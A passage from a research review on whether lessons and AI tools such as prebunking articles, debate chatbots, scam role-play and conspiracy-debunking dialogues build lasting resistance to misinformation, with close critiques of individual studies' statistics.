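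The repeated video's results are harder to reconcile with the model. It improved memory slightly more than the memory booster did (by 0.33 standard deviations against 0.27, compared with no booster), but its effect on telling manipulative posts from neutral ones was only 0.25. If resistance depended mainly on remembering the lesson, the repeated video should have done at least as well as the memory booster. Perhaps seeing the same video twice helps people recall its examples, while a second explanation helps them understand the trick. The 12 questions may not distinguish recall from understanding.

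### Months of teaching

All of these lessons were short, even with a single booster added. Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to a school course in *Countering Misinformation Early*. They worked with a government agency in Bihar, India's poorest state, where 13,592 students aged 13 to 18 from 583 villages signed up for a free certificate course. The researchers then randomly assigned each village to lessons about misinformation or lessons in conversational English.

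The misinformation course had four 90-minute sessions over 14 weeks, with homework in between. Students learned about biases, how to check sources and how to decide what to share. Each session after the first reviewed earlier material. In one exercise, a student played a child whose parent shares a false health claim at dinner, and had to find a way to talk about it.

In the weeks after the course, the students judged four true and four false health claims, only two of which had come up in class. Their discernment was 0.32 standard deviations higher than that of the students who had learned English. About four months after the course, the researchers phoned 2,059 of the students, and the difference was still 0.26 standard deviations, about 81% of the original effect.

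The students were also 0.31 standard deviations better at judging political news. The course had avoided politics, and the stories had gone viral during the 2024 election, after the lessons ended. This is strong evidence of transfer, and memory of particular examples is a much less plausible explanation here than in the video and text experiments.

Added suspicion doesn't seem to explain it either. Right after the course, the students were slightly more sceptical of true health claims as well as false ones. Four months later, they were still much less likely to believe false claims, but their belief in true ones was not significantly lower. This was not a demanding test, because the true health claims were easy (one was that smoking causes lung cancer). But on the political stories, too, the whole gain came from rejecting false items, and practically nothing changed on true ones.

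Oddly, the students did no better than the comparison group on questions about the biases they had studied. Amar and colleagues suggest this was because the concepts were hard, the lesson on them was at least two months old, and the course emphasized using ideas over memorizing them. The students kept the skill without being able to define the concepts, so resistance may depend on a kind of memory that a quiz about the lesson doesn't measure.

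It is hard to say which part of the course caused the benefit, because the course combined repetition, discussion with classmates, homework, official backing and unusually good teachers, some of whom were journalists and fact-checkers. The English teachers came from a separate pool, so differences between the teachers may account for some of the effect. Students who attended only one session showed no benefit, and most outcomes improved only after three sessions. However, the students who kept coming may have been keener to begin with.

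The course also affected students' behaviour less than their judgment. The researchers offered students a choice between a newspaper and an entertainment magazine in a lottery, and invited them to volunteer as "truth ambassadors" who would correct rumours in a crisis. The course had no significant overall effect on these two measures combined, but it did have a significant effect among boys.

A trial in South Africa used much smaller lessons over a longer period. J-PAL's *Combating Misinformation using Fact-Checking via WhatsApp in South Africa* reports that 8,947 adult Facebook users took part. Every two weeks for six months, the organization Africa Check sent about half of them three fact-checks on WhatsApp, either as one-sentence summaries with links or as a podcast. Some people could also earn money by answering quiz questions about the fact-checks. Others got quizzes on unrelated subjects.

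People who had this incentive became better at telling true stories from false ones, including stories that the fact-checks had not covered. They mainly became more sceptical of false stories, and their confidence in true ones did not change consistently. They did not verify stories more often or change how much news they got from social media. Amar and colleagues count the trial among the few whose effects come close to their own.

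People were paid through the quizzes to read the fact-checks, but the quizzes also made them recall what they had read, which Capewell and colleagues found to be important. Either the payment or the recall could explain the gain. Bowles (2022), in *Does the effect of repeated exposure to fact-checks to combat misinformation vary*, registered a follow-up about nine months after the fact-checks ended to find out how long the gain lasts.

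### When repeated training fails

Workplace phishing training is a tougher test because it measures what people do when they don't know they are being tested. Phishing emails pose as messages from someone people trust to get them to click a harmful link or hand over a password. Many employers send their staff harmless imitations and show a short lesson to anyone who falls for one.

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, ran ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months with more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organization. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course were no less likely to fall for the emails than those who had taken it long before. Lessons shown to employees after they fell for an email lowered the failure rate by only about two percentage points compared with no training.

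This training is spaced out over months, comes right after a mistake and uses realistic examples, all of which the memory research recommends. But most employees spent very little time on the lessons, and someone who closes the page without reading the lesson has nothing to remember. The Bihar students and the South Africans had more reason to pay attention. The students had a teacher in the room and could earn a certificate, and the South Africans could earn money. Boosters won't help much unless people have a reason to pay attention to them.

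### Practice and the length of a lesson

Short lessons can work as well as longer ones. Maertens and colleagues found that a 30-second version of their video could be as effective as the full version of nearly two minutes. In South Africa, the one-sentence summaries improved discernment at least as much as podcasts of six to eight minutes. In experiments by Capewell and colleagues, whether people used the lesson straight away made a large difference.

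The Bihar course was both long, at six hours of teaching, and spaced out, so it doesn't show that spacing alone would be enough. Researchers would have to test this by teaching one group for six hours in a single day and another for the same six hours over several months. Until someone does, the case for spacing rests partly on general research on memory.

Still, a teacher with ten minutes would probably do better to split them across several days than to give a single talk. The first few minutes could explain a trick and have the learner judge new examples, including honest messages that resemble the trick. The teacher could use the remaining minutes on later days to explain it again, each time with new examples. An AI tutor could do this easily, since it can produce examples on demand and adjust them to the learner's mistakes. It should not wait until the following week to start the practice,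 because a lesson without practice may have stopped working by then.

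## Can an AI do the teaching?

A prebunking video is the same for every viewer, and someone has to write and film it before the rumour arrives. An AI could write a lesson within hours of a rumour first appearing, argue with each person about the points they find convincing, and supply fresh examples for practice. Researchers have tried AI as a writer, a debating partner, a pretend scammer and a tutor in source checking.

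Most of the trials below measured whether people believed a particular rumour less, held a true belief more firmly or recognized the tricks they had just studied. Only one tested whether people could tell true claims from false ones some time after they had stopped using the AI.

### Lessons written on demand

The case for using AI for its speed comes from an experiment with 4,293 American voters before the 2024 election, described in a university news article, *Using AI to fight election misinformation works, WashU research finds* (Savat, 2026). Participants read a short AI-written article about one of five election rumours, or an unrelated one about remote work and city planning. They then read a persuasive piece promoting the rumour, adapted from the news site Breitbart. Belief in the rumour rose by 0.43 points on a ten-point scale among people who had read the unrelated article, and fell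 slightly among those who had read about the rumour. The effect was smaller a week later.

After experts had refined the AI's instructions, articles straight from the AI worked no worse than articles that people had reviewed further. Most of the expert work therefore goes into the instructions, which can serve for many rumours. But the AI still needs reliable facts to write from, and there may be none in the first hours of a rumour.

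Researchers have also used AI to test a lesson. Before their trial with real people, Guo and colleagues gave their lesson on persuasion strategies to a language model that answered as American adults, with profiles built from real survey answers. The lesson improved the simulated adults' discernment. In real people, the gain on the same measure was too small to rule out chance. Simulated readers might help to weed out bad drafts, but a lesson that works on them still needs a trial with real people.

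Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, ran a larger trial with 5,432 registered voters in the two weeks before the same election. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the lessons, each about one of two rumours: that non-citizens were voting, or that voter rolls were full of dead people and 150-year-olds. Some participants got the lesson as an article and others as a conversation with a chatbot. A comparison group got articles or conversations about making a voting plan and about the voting rights of people with criminal convictions. Everyone then read two published articles promoting the rumours. After the election, one to three weeks later, 4,385 of them answered the questions again.

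| Effect of the lesson, in points on a 0–10 scale | Right away | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumours it covered | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in the other topic's rumours (see below) | −0.24 | −0.22 |
| Trust in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08* |

*Not statistically significant.

These effects are small. Average belief in the rumours was 4.7 before the lesson, with Democrats around 2.5 and Republicans around 7. Still, the lesson more than cancelled the effect of the two articles. The articles raised belief by 0.19 points in the comparison group, but belief in the lesson group fell by 0.13 points.

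The figures for the other topic are half the published ones. Linegar and colleagues report effects of 0.48 and 0.44 points, which would mean the lesson worked better on rumours it never mentioned than on those it covered. But their regression tables imply that average belief in the other topic's rumours started at about 9.6. Topics were assigned at random, so the average should have been about 4.7 for both. The researchers probably added each person's ratings of two rumours together, in which case the effect on each rumour is half as large.

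Even halved, this is decent evidence of transfer, though only to a closely related topic. The chatbot could also draw on general facts about election security from a US government agency, so people may have learned how elections work instead of how to recognize a rumour. That would help them with another rumour about voter rolls but not with one about vaccines.

Participants rated only false claims, so the trial didn't measure discernment. General cynicism probably doesn't explain the results, because participants also came to trust the vote count more. But someone who had learned to dismiss *every* report of trouble at the polls, true or false, would also believe fewer rumours and trust the count more. To rule this out, researchers would have to include some true reports, such as one about a county that sent out faulty ballots.

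The effect on trust was also narrow and did not extend significantly to people's own ballots or their county's count. After the election, Republicans, whose candidate had won, became about a point more trusting relative to Democrats. A swing that large could easily hide an effect of a sixth of a point.

### Did the conversation help?

Linegar and colleagues had predicted that the chatbot would work better than the article. In a simpler analysis that separates the two formats, the article lowered belief in the rumours by 0.66 points right away, compared with about 0.29 for the chatbot. The chatbot raised trust in the national count by 0.20 points, compared with 0.02 for the article. Neither difference between the formats was statistically significant.

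The trial could not determine whether the article did better than the chatbot on rumour belief or about equally well, because the researchers gave the chatbot to about 90% of participants. Only 624 people were in the article groups, and roughly half of them read the comparison articles. The margin of error for the difference in rumour belief runs from almost zero to 0.74 points in the article's favour, so a large advantage for the chatbot is unlikely.

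Part of the chatbot's problem was that 31% of the people assigned to it sent fewer than three messages. If the lesson had no effect on them, its effect on the rest would have been about 0.43 points, still no better than the estimate for the article. The participants were paid to take the survey and were presumably more patient than someone who comes across a chatbot on a news site.

A campaign's editor can check an article once and then show it to millions of people at almost no cost. A chatbot needs people who are willing to talk to it, and it may make mistakes in conversations that nobody else sees. If articles and chatbots work about equally well, AI's main contribution to prebunking may be writing the articles quickly.

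However, this was a weak test of tailored argument, because the chatbot followed a fixed script: an introduction, one article, a second article and a closing question about whether the person's thinking had changed. It could answer questions, but mostly it delivered the articles in pieces. A chatbot with more freedom might do better.

### Arguing with a chatbot

Szabó, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation*, built one. On their website, MindFort, a chatbot called Forty first appears to believe a misconception and then helps the user to refute it. Each lesson has five stages:

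1. The participant rates how certain they are of a true claim, for example about the benefits of dental hygiene, on a 15-point scale.
2. They chat with Forty about misconceptions on the topic.
3. They rate their certainty again.
4. They read a persuasive essay against the claim, complete with misused citations.
5. They rate their certainty a third time.

For comparison, the researchers replaced the chat with reading an essay supporting the claim, writing a refutation of four misconceptions, or nothing. They recruited 65 people and excluded four who failed an attention check, leaving 61. Each person went through all four versions, each on a different topic.

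After the misleading essay, certainty fell by 2.2 points without a lesson, 1.8 after reading, 1.6 after writing and 0.5 after chatting with the chatbot. In direct comparisons, the chatbot did significantly better than no lesson, but not significantly better than reading or writing. Its advantage over both became significant when Szabó and colleagues adjusted for how far each person's certainty had fallen without a lesson, although an overall test showed no sign of a difference among the three methods.

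Other analyses in the same article are much less favourable to the chatbot. A model that allowed for differences between people and between topics showed no significant benefit from any of the lessons, and its estimate was slightly better for reading than for the chatbot. Certainty fell by 0.54 points with reading and by 1.35 with the chatbot when measured from the first rating instead of the second.

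That last figure doesn't fit the others, because certainty rose by 0.24 points during the chat and fell by 0.5 after the essay, which should add up to a loss of about 0.3. Szabó and colleagues removed outliers before the analysis, and if they did this separately for each measure, each average covers a slightly different set of people. The ranking of the methods would then depend on a few extreme answers. So there is some evidence that arguing with the chatbot is better than nothing, but little evidence that it is better than reading an essay.

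Even a clearly positive result would have shown only that people held on to a belief, because the essay used the same misconceptions as the lesson and came straight after it.

Szabó and colleagues also found that the chatbot, Forty, kept offering help while playing the user's opponent, so it posed little of the threat that an inoculation needs. One participant noticed that Forty "seemed to change its position". The researchers suggest using two chatbots, one to attack the belief and one to help the user defend it.

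### Practising on a pretend scammer

Scams are a more natural subject for role-play because they usually happen in conversation. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Experiencer, Helper, or Observer*, worked with 144 people aged 50 or over at a community centre in China. Everyone first read about common signs of fraud, such as a promise of high returns with low risk or a free service offered as bait. Then they split into four groups:

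- one group chatted with GPT-4o playing a scammer, in a window that looked like the messaging app WeChat;
- one group chatted with GPT-4o playing a potential victim, and tried to talk the victim out of it;
- one group read scam conversations;
- one group did nothing more.

In the test, participants read a scam conversation and ticked which of six signs of fraud it contained. Both groups that had chatted with the AI did significantly better than the group that had only read the first materials. People who had advised a victim scored highest on average, though not significantly higher than those who had faced the scammer.

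The chat logs suggest why helping might work better. All three signs planned for a conversation came up in 90% of the chats with a victim but only 35% of the chats with a scammer, mostly because people lost interest or broke off early. Breaking off is the right response to a real scammer, but in a lesson it means missing the rest of the material. People have a reason to continue the chat when a victim keeps asking them for advice.

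Some of the benefit may come from extra time, since the comparison group stopped after reading while the others went on working with the same signs. A month later, 84 people came back for a test with new scam conversations, and the groups no longer differed significantly. The trained groups had kept their scores, and the comparison group's scores had risen slightly. With only 17 to 31 people per group, the test was too small to show whether the benefit lasted.

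Deng and colleagues deliberately used only scam conversations in the test, because they wanted to measure whether people recognized particular signs. Someone who ticked every box would still have scored 0.67 out of 1. The trial therefore can't show whether participants would now mistake a real message from their bank or doctor for fraud, which could harm an older person.

AI can also play the audience in a training game. Szabó and colleagues describe one by Huiyun Tang and colleagues, in which players learn the tricks of misinformation by trying to convince a simulated public of AI agents. They write that the game made players better at recognizing misinformation, but give no figures.

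### A tutor for checking sources

The trial that comes closest to testing a lasting skill had the least encouraging result. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) studied real photographs with false captions in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*. One photograph showed a 2020 rally for the president in Amish Ohio, but its caption was about Amish voters registering in Pennsylvania in 2024. Because such photographs are unaltered, people have to find out where they come from.

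About 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore took part. In one group, a chatbot led them through a five-step check. It asked whether the picture fitted the caption, whether the caption fitted the evidence, who the source was and what the surrounding evidence showed, then summed up and gave a verdict. Other groups got a written explanation, links to sources or no help.

Right afterwards, the chatbot group's discernment was 0.10 standard deviations higher than that of the group without help. The gains from the written explanation (0.04) and the links (0.02) were not significant. All three kinds of help made people slightly less willing to share the false items. A week later, when people judged items without help, none of the groups had a significant advantage in discernment.

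The discernment score may also reflect general suspicion rather than an ability to tell true from false. It averages a person's accuracy over all the items they rated, so suspicion alone would raise it if most of the items were false. Jaidka and colleagues describe all six items as misinformation in one place and as a mix of true and false in another.

They go further and argue that the chatbot group declined, in India even on claims the chatbot had never discussed. The evidence for this is weaker. Over the week, the chatbot group's score fell 0.10 points more on a five-point scale than the score of the group without help, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. The chatbot group had also started about 0.07 points ahead, so most of the extra fall was the loss of its earlier gain.

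Two results for single countries were significant, but the one from India used a single false item as its baseline, and the one from Singapore appeared only on items that people had seen before. In a further test on later items, people who had used the chatbot did slightly worse in India, about the same in Singapore and better in the United States, but none of these differences was significant. The trial is good evidence that the chatbot has no large lasting benefit, but poor evidence that it does harm.

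The chatbot's verdict may have given people a reason not to learn the method. Fewer than 2% of the conversations ended with a substantive comment, but most of those comments accepted the verdict without reasoning. One American wrote, "I will accept this as fact".

One session is also little time to teach people to resist manipulation. The chats with the pretend scammer or victim averaged under five minutes, and Szabó and colleagues kept each task to about ten minutes. The schoolchildren in Bihar had six hours of lessons. None of these trials used AI to teach a course over weeks or months, though being able to do so might be its most useful advantage. Rani and colleagues did bring people back, but only to discuss particular headlines. A fair test of an AI teacher would need a course of several months, followed by an unaided test some months later.

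## When an AI corrects a false belief, does any skill remain?

AI has been better at changing people's existing beliefs than at teaching them to judge new claims. The best-known results concern conspiracy theories. Many psychologists had thought that facts could do little to weaken belief in them, because people adopt these theories to satisfy needs such as certainty or a sense of control.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

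Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested this view on Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each conversation followed the same steps:

1. The participant describes a theory they find convincing and the evidence that led them to it.
2. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, condenses the theory into one sentence, and the participant rates their belief in it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
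3. The model, which has instructions to argue the participant out of the belief, responds to their evidence over three rounds of messages.
4. The participant rates the sentence again.

The conversation took about eight minutes. A control group talked to the same model about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions.

Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. On average, people lost about a fifth of their initial belief. Most still leaned towards their theory afterwards, but 27% of those in the first experiment ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading.

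The researchers questioned participants in the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and found no significant change. At two months, the margin of error allows for a rebound of at most a little over two points. The effects of short lessons about manipulation fade much faster, perhaps because people have to recall a lesson at the right moment, while a changed belief lasts until something reverses it.

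These figures predate a correction. In 2026, *Science*, which had published the article, warned readers of problems with it. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explains that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data covering 2,044 believers instead of 2,190. The drop in belief is still about 20% and still lasts two months. According to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

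Costello and colleagues report effects of 1.15 and 0.79 standard deviations, compared with an average of 0.16 across 273 effect sizes in a meta-analysis of earlier attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs. This comparison exaggerates the AI's advantage. The researchers kept only people who rated their theory at 50 or above, so the first ratings had a standard deviation of only about 15 points. Dividing the drop in belief by such a small standard deviation gives a large effect. With a more ordinary spread of 25 points, the same drops would be about 0.7 and 0.5 standard deviations. Some of the earlier studies also showed their arguments to people chosen at random, many of whom had no conspiracy belief to reduce. Still, even the adjusted effects are at least three times the earlier average, which is impressive for eight minutes of conversation.

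### Which part of the conversation matters

In a later article, *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed the conversation one feature at a time to see which changes would weaken its effect. The two experiments had 2,193 participants.

| Version of the conversation | Average drop in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Original | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
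| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants told that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
| Original | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Unrelated conversation | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, only the version without facts did clearly worse than the original. The researchers could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points or more, so the other changes may have small effects. The single message kept an estimated 79% of the original effect, with an uncertainty range of 58% to 101%. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but those with low trust still moved by about 11 points.

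The facts seem to work best when they answer a person's own reasons. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran similar conversations in the days after two American shootings: the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The conversations lowered belief by about seven points more than an unrelated chat did. A fixed list of 15 facts about the event, with sources, lowered it by only about one point more than the chat. (Breaking news is also where an AI is most likely to be out of date. In 34 conversations, the model wrongly told people that Kirk had not been murdered.)

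*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* tested with 955 people whether the effect depends on participants knowing that they are talking to an AI. Dolan (2025) reports in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* that participants' beliefs changed either way.

Researchers have also extended the method to some stubborn political beliefs. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, reduced belief in fraud claims about the 2020 election among 1,802 Republicans who had endorsed them. Tailoring the arguments to people's values worked no better than tailoring them to people's information. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, had similar success with beliefs that have circulated for centuries. The method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories, as Costello,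 Pelrine and colleagues (2026) showed in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* by telling the AI to argue for them.

Tailored facts are important for correcting a false belief, but this gives little reason to expect the person to learn a skill. The AI does the hard part, which is finding facts that answer that person's reasons. Someone who changes their mind after a single message has practised only reading. When they meet a different theory, they will need different facts and have to find them without the AI.

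### Are people less receptive to the next theory?

Some evidence suggests that the effect spreads to other conspiracy theories. In the first 2024 experiment, Costello and colleagues also asked about 15 popular conspiracy theories, most of which had never come up in the conversation. Average belief in them fell by 3.1 points right after the conversation, while it rose by 1.6 points in the control group. Two months later, it was still 2.5 points below where it started. For theories that people believed at the outset, the gap between the treatment and control groups after two months was 5.3 points. In the second experiment, people also became more willing to unfollow social media accounts that promoted their theory, which might protect them even if their judgment stayed the same.

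But correcting one belief can weaken related ones without improving judgment. Conspiracy theories support one another, so someone who stops believing that the government staged one attack has less reason to suspect it of staging others. And all 15 theories were false, so dismissing every accusation against powerful people would have produced the same scores.

A few participants named a real conspiracy as their theory, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's mind-control experiments. The conversation did not lower their belief on average. This suggests, reassuringly, that the AI didn't argue people out of the truth, but only about 1% of participants were in this group, and the margin of error was more than 45 points in each direction. The result also doesn't show how well those people would judge the next accusation by themselves.

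A better test is to wait for a new event and see how people interpret it. Costello, Rabb and colleagues did this twice. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman hid on Trump's property, and prosecutors later charged him with attempted assassination. The researchers surveyed 270 of the people who had believed a conspiracy theory about the first attempt. Compared with the rest, those who had talked to the debunking AI had about half the odds of thinking that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about the second attempt.

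The other test was larger and preregistered, and the effect did not appear. Two and a half weeks after Kirk's death, an attacker shot people at a Mormon church in Michigan and set it on fire. The researchers surveyed 872 people who had believed a conspiracy theory about Kirk. Those who had talked to the debunking AI were only 0.5 points less inclined to believe in a conspiracy about the church attack, with a margin of error from 3.3 points less to 2.4 points more. They also scored 3.3 points lower on belief in popular conspiracy theories, but this difference was barely significant, and it was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for which participants had come back.

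The church survey may have been too small to detect a realistic effect. In a separate analysis, the researchers estimated that about 12% of each person's change of mind about Kirk carried over to the church attack. Applied to a drop of seven or eight points, that is less than one point. (The 12% is a correlation, so something other than the conversation could explain it.)

The second attempt on Trump resembled the first, so people could reuse the same arguments, while the attack on a Michigan church had little to do with Kirk's death. The Trump result could also be a fluke, since that experiment was smaller and not preregistered. The AI argued differently in the two experiments, too. Almost nothing was known about Trump's first attacker, so the AI relied less on facts than it does with older theories. It more often urged caution, asked questions to make people reflect, and recommended credible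 sources. After Kirk's death, it had more facts and used them. Unlike facts about Kirk's killer, advice to wait for evidence applies just as well to the next shooting.

If this explanation is right, an AI could build more lasting skill by teaching habits of judgment than by winning an argument about one event. The two experiments differ in too many ways to establish this. Researchers would have to assign the AI's approach at random, as Costello, Rabb and colleagues propose, and then test people on later events, including some in which officials really are hiding something.

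### A month of checking news with a chatbot

Rani and colleagues tested more directly whether people learn from being corrected. They adapted the instructions from the conspiracy experiments for a chatbot that discussed news pictures and headlines, some real and some made by AI. The chatbot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could search Google for evidence. It persuaded participants who started with the wrong answer to change it in 81% of conversations, and those who started with the right answer kept it in 99%.

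In each session, in weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged items alone both before and after using the chatbot.

| Comparison | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| With the chatbot, compared with just before it (average of three sessions) | +21.3 |
| Alone, before using the chatbot, week 4 compared with week 0 | −6.8* |
| Alone, straight after using the chatbot, week 4 compared with week 0 | −15.3 |

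*Not statistically significant.

People's accuracy declined significantly only on fabricated items. When tested right after using the chatbot, they scored about 13 points lower on these items in each session than in the one before, while their accuracy on real news stayed about the same.

The low scores came minutes after people had used the chatbot for the third time, so they don't show a lasting loss. At the start of that session, two weeks after people had last used the chatbot, their scores were not significantly lower than at the beginning of the study. *Althea* (2026), an article about another AI fact-checking system, describes the result as "a significant decline in unassisted detection four weeks later", but nobody spent four weeks without the chatbot.

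### Evidence of harm, or only of no learning?

Rani and colleagues conclude that AI help "may ultimately degrade long-term misinformation detection abilities". Their experiment is too weak to support this, mainly because it had no group that judged the same items without a chatbot, and such a group might have got worse as well.

Scores may have fallen because the later items were harder. Rani and colleagues divided only 49 items among the sessions, and their statistical model didn't adjust for differences in difficulty. Scores fell only on the fake stories. If people had simply become more trusting, they should also have accepted more of the real stories, and if they had become careless, they should have made more mistakes on both kinds. The pattern would fit later fakes being more convincing, but it would also fit people no longer noticing the signs of a fake, so it can't show which explanation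 is right.

The test was also very short. Each person judged two new fakes per session, so a fall of about 26 points over the month amounts to half a fake per person. (Rani and colleagues report 1,512 ratings for each stage of the study, but 67 people judging four items in three sessions make only 804.)

Fatigue could also explain the decline. The last test came at the end of a 40-minute session, after up to nine rounds of discussion about each of four items. People were presumably tired in the first session too, so fatigue would explain the decline only if they had less patience by the third. That is plausible for paid participants repeating the same task, and Rani and colleagues acknowledge that fatigue may have played a part.

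The study recruited 105 people, of whom 28 dropped out and another 10 failed attention checks. The analysis follows the remaining 67 throughout, so these losses don't explain the decline, but those who stayed may have been unusually patient or unusually fond of the chatbot.

The evidence against lasting learning is stronger than the evidence for harm. At the start of the third session, after two earlier sessions with the chatbot, the margin of error for people's change in accuracy ran from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7. Even a 1.7-point gain would be tiny next to the 21 points they gained with the chatbot's help. Harder items could have hidden some learning or created the appearance of harm. But Jaidka and colleagues, who had a comparison group, also found no significant advantage from their chatbot a week later. So two quite different experiments found no lasting improvement, while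 the evidence for harm comes mostly from one small experiment without a control group.

The argument that people did not learn applies only to help like that of Rani and colleagues' chatbot, which was built to persuade people of the right answer and looked up the evidence for them. Conversations with more guiding questions went with better unaided scores, though this is only a correlation. The test may also have missed something that people did learn. One participant said in week 4 that the AI had taught them to compare a story across "many credible sources". That is good advice, but participants could not have used it on the unaided items if, as seems likely, they judged them without looking anything up.

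People's accounts of their own learning are hard to interpret. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 as "progressive learners", who came to feel that the AI was teaching them. They write that this group's actual performance declined, but the decline they report is an average for all participants. The categories are also unreliable. One participant, who described being "fairly passive" while the chatbot checked the stories, appears among both the "growing skeptics" and the "dependency developers".

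The same caution applies to the finding that participants used more phrases expressing agreement with the chatbot over the month, which Rani and colleagues take as a sign of growing reliance. However, they had removed the six of the original 55 items that the chatbot got wrong. It is sensible to learn to agree more often with an adviser that is nearly always right, but this becomes a problem when the adviser makes mistakes.

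### What happens when the AI is wrong

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment that used ChatGPT's fact-checks without correcting their mistakes. The 2,159 American participants saw 40 political headlines, half of them true. One group saw only the headlines, a second also saw ChatGPT's verdict on each one, a third could click to see the verdict, and a fourth saw fact-checks written by people. Half of the participants said whether they believed each headline, and the other half said whether they would share it.

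ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, confirming only three, calling four false and expressing uncertainty about the other 13.

ChatGPT's verdicts did not significantly lower discernment overall, despite the article's title. Discernment, the gap between the share of true headlines people believed and the share of false ones, was 4.5 percentage points smaller when people saw the verdicts, but that difference could be chance. It was practically unchanged when they could choose whether to look. The verdicts did harm in particular cases. Belief in true headlines fell by about 13 points when ChatGPT called them false, and belief in false headlines rose by about nine points when it was unsure about them, though the second result rests on just two headlines.

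The human-written fact-checks widened the gap by 18 points, almost entirely by making people more willing to believe true headlines. ChatGPT could hardly have done the same, since it confirmed only three of the true headlines. The model was ChatGPT 3.5, which had no web access and often replied that it had no information on whether something had happened. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people rely on a weak fact-checker, and it is a poor guide to current systems.

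People who chose to look at ChatGPT's verdicts were also more likely to believe false headlines, even ones that ChatGPT had correctly called false. The verdicts may not have caused this, because people chose which ones to see. Perhaps they checked the headlines they were already inclined to believe.

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) reports better results from a newer trial of live chatbots that were set up for fact-checking and could search the web. The researchers suggest that their findings differ from DeVerna and colleagues' because the chatbots could search, the headlines were more recent, and people could ask as many questions as they liked instead of reading a screenshot. But wrong verdicts still swayed people, as they had in the earlier experiment. Better models will give fewer wrong verdicts, but people who have learned nothing from the correct ones will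 be no better at noticing the mistakes that remain.

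## Does regular reliance on AI weaken people's own judgment?

Rani and colleagues warned that AI help might reduce people's ability to judge news on their own, but their experiment was too weak to show it. There is more evidence from school mathematics, programming and medicine. People often discuss this evidence as deskilling, although much of it isn't about losing a skill.

### Three ways to do badly without the AI

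Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla have spent a year asking a chatbot about every suspicious photograph, and then all fail a test without it. Anna never learned to check a photograph because the chatbot always did it for her, so she needs lessons. Ben was good at it a year ago but has got worse, so he needs practice. Carla could still do it but doesn't make the effort, so she might only need a reason to care.

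A single test can't tell them apart. Each problem calls for a different kind of study:

| Problem | What a study needs |
|---|---|
| Never learning the skill | Beginners who learn with or without AI, assigned at random, and then take an unaided test |
| Losing the skill (deskilling) | Skilled people who take unaided tests before and after a period of AI use, and similar people who keep working without AI |
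| Not using the skill | An unaided test with and without a good reason to try, such as payment for correct answers |

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, warns against measuring whether AI has weakened people's judgment by comparing their scores with the AI to their scores just after losing it. That gap only shows how much the AI was contributing. If someone scores 90% with the chatbot and 60% without it, their own judgment may be worse than it was a year ago, the same, or better.

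The results also depend on the comparison group. People who practised with AI can do worse than people who practised alone, yet better than people who spent the time on something else. Trattner therefore recommends including both comparison groups. Most of the trials below include only people who practised alone, so they can show whether practising with AI is less effective than practising alone, but not whether it leaves people worse off than not practising at all.

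### Learning less in the first place

The best-known trial with beginners, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), involved nearly a thousand high school students in mathematics lessons. Some practised with GPT-4 in an ordinary chat window, some with a version set up to give hints instead of answers, and some without AI. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, the trial ran in about fifty classrooms at a Turkish school and included four 90-minute sessions. The students then took an exam without AI.

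| Group | Practice problems, compared with no AI | Exam without AI, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% better | About the same |

The 17% loss is real but modest. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, put it at 0.19 standard deviations. Students who got hints from an AI did more than twice as well in practice as students without AI, but only matched them in the exam, the broadcaster KQED reports. Good results with an AI, even one designed to protect learning, are therefore a poor guide to what people can later do without it.

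The students who used AI were also too optimistic about their learning, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among adults. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could use an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o that could write the complete code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

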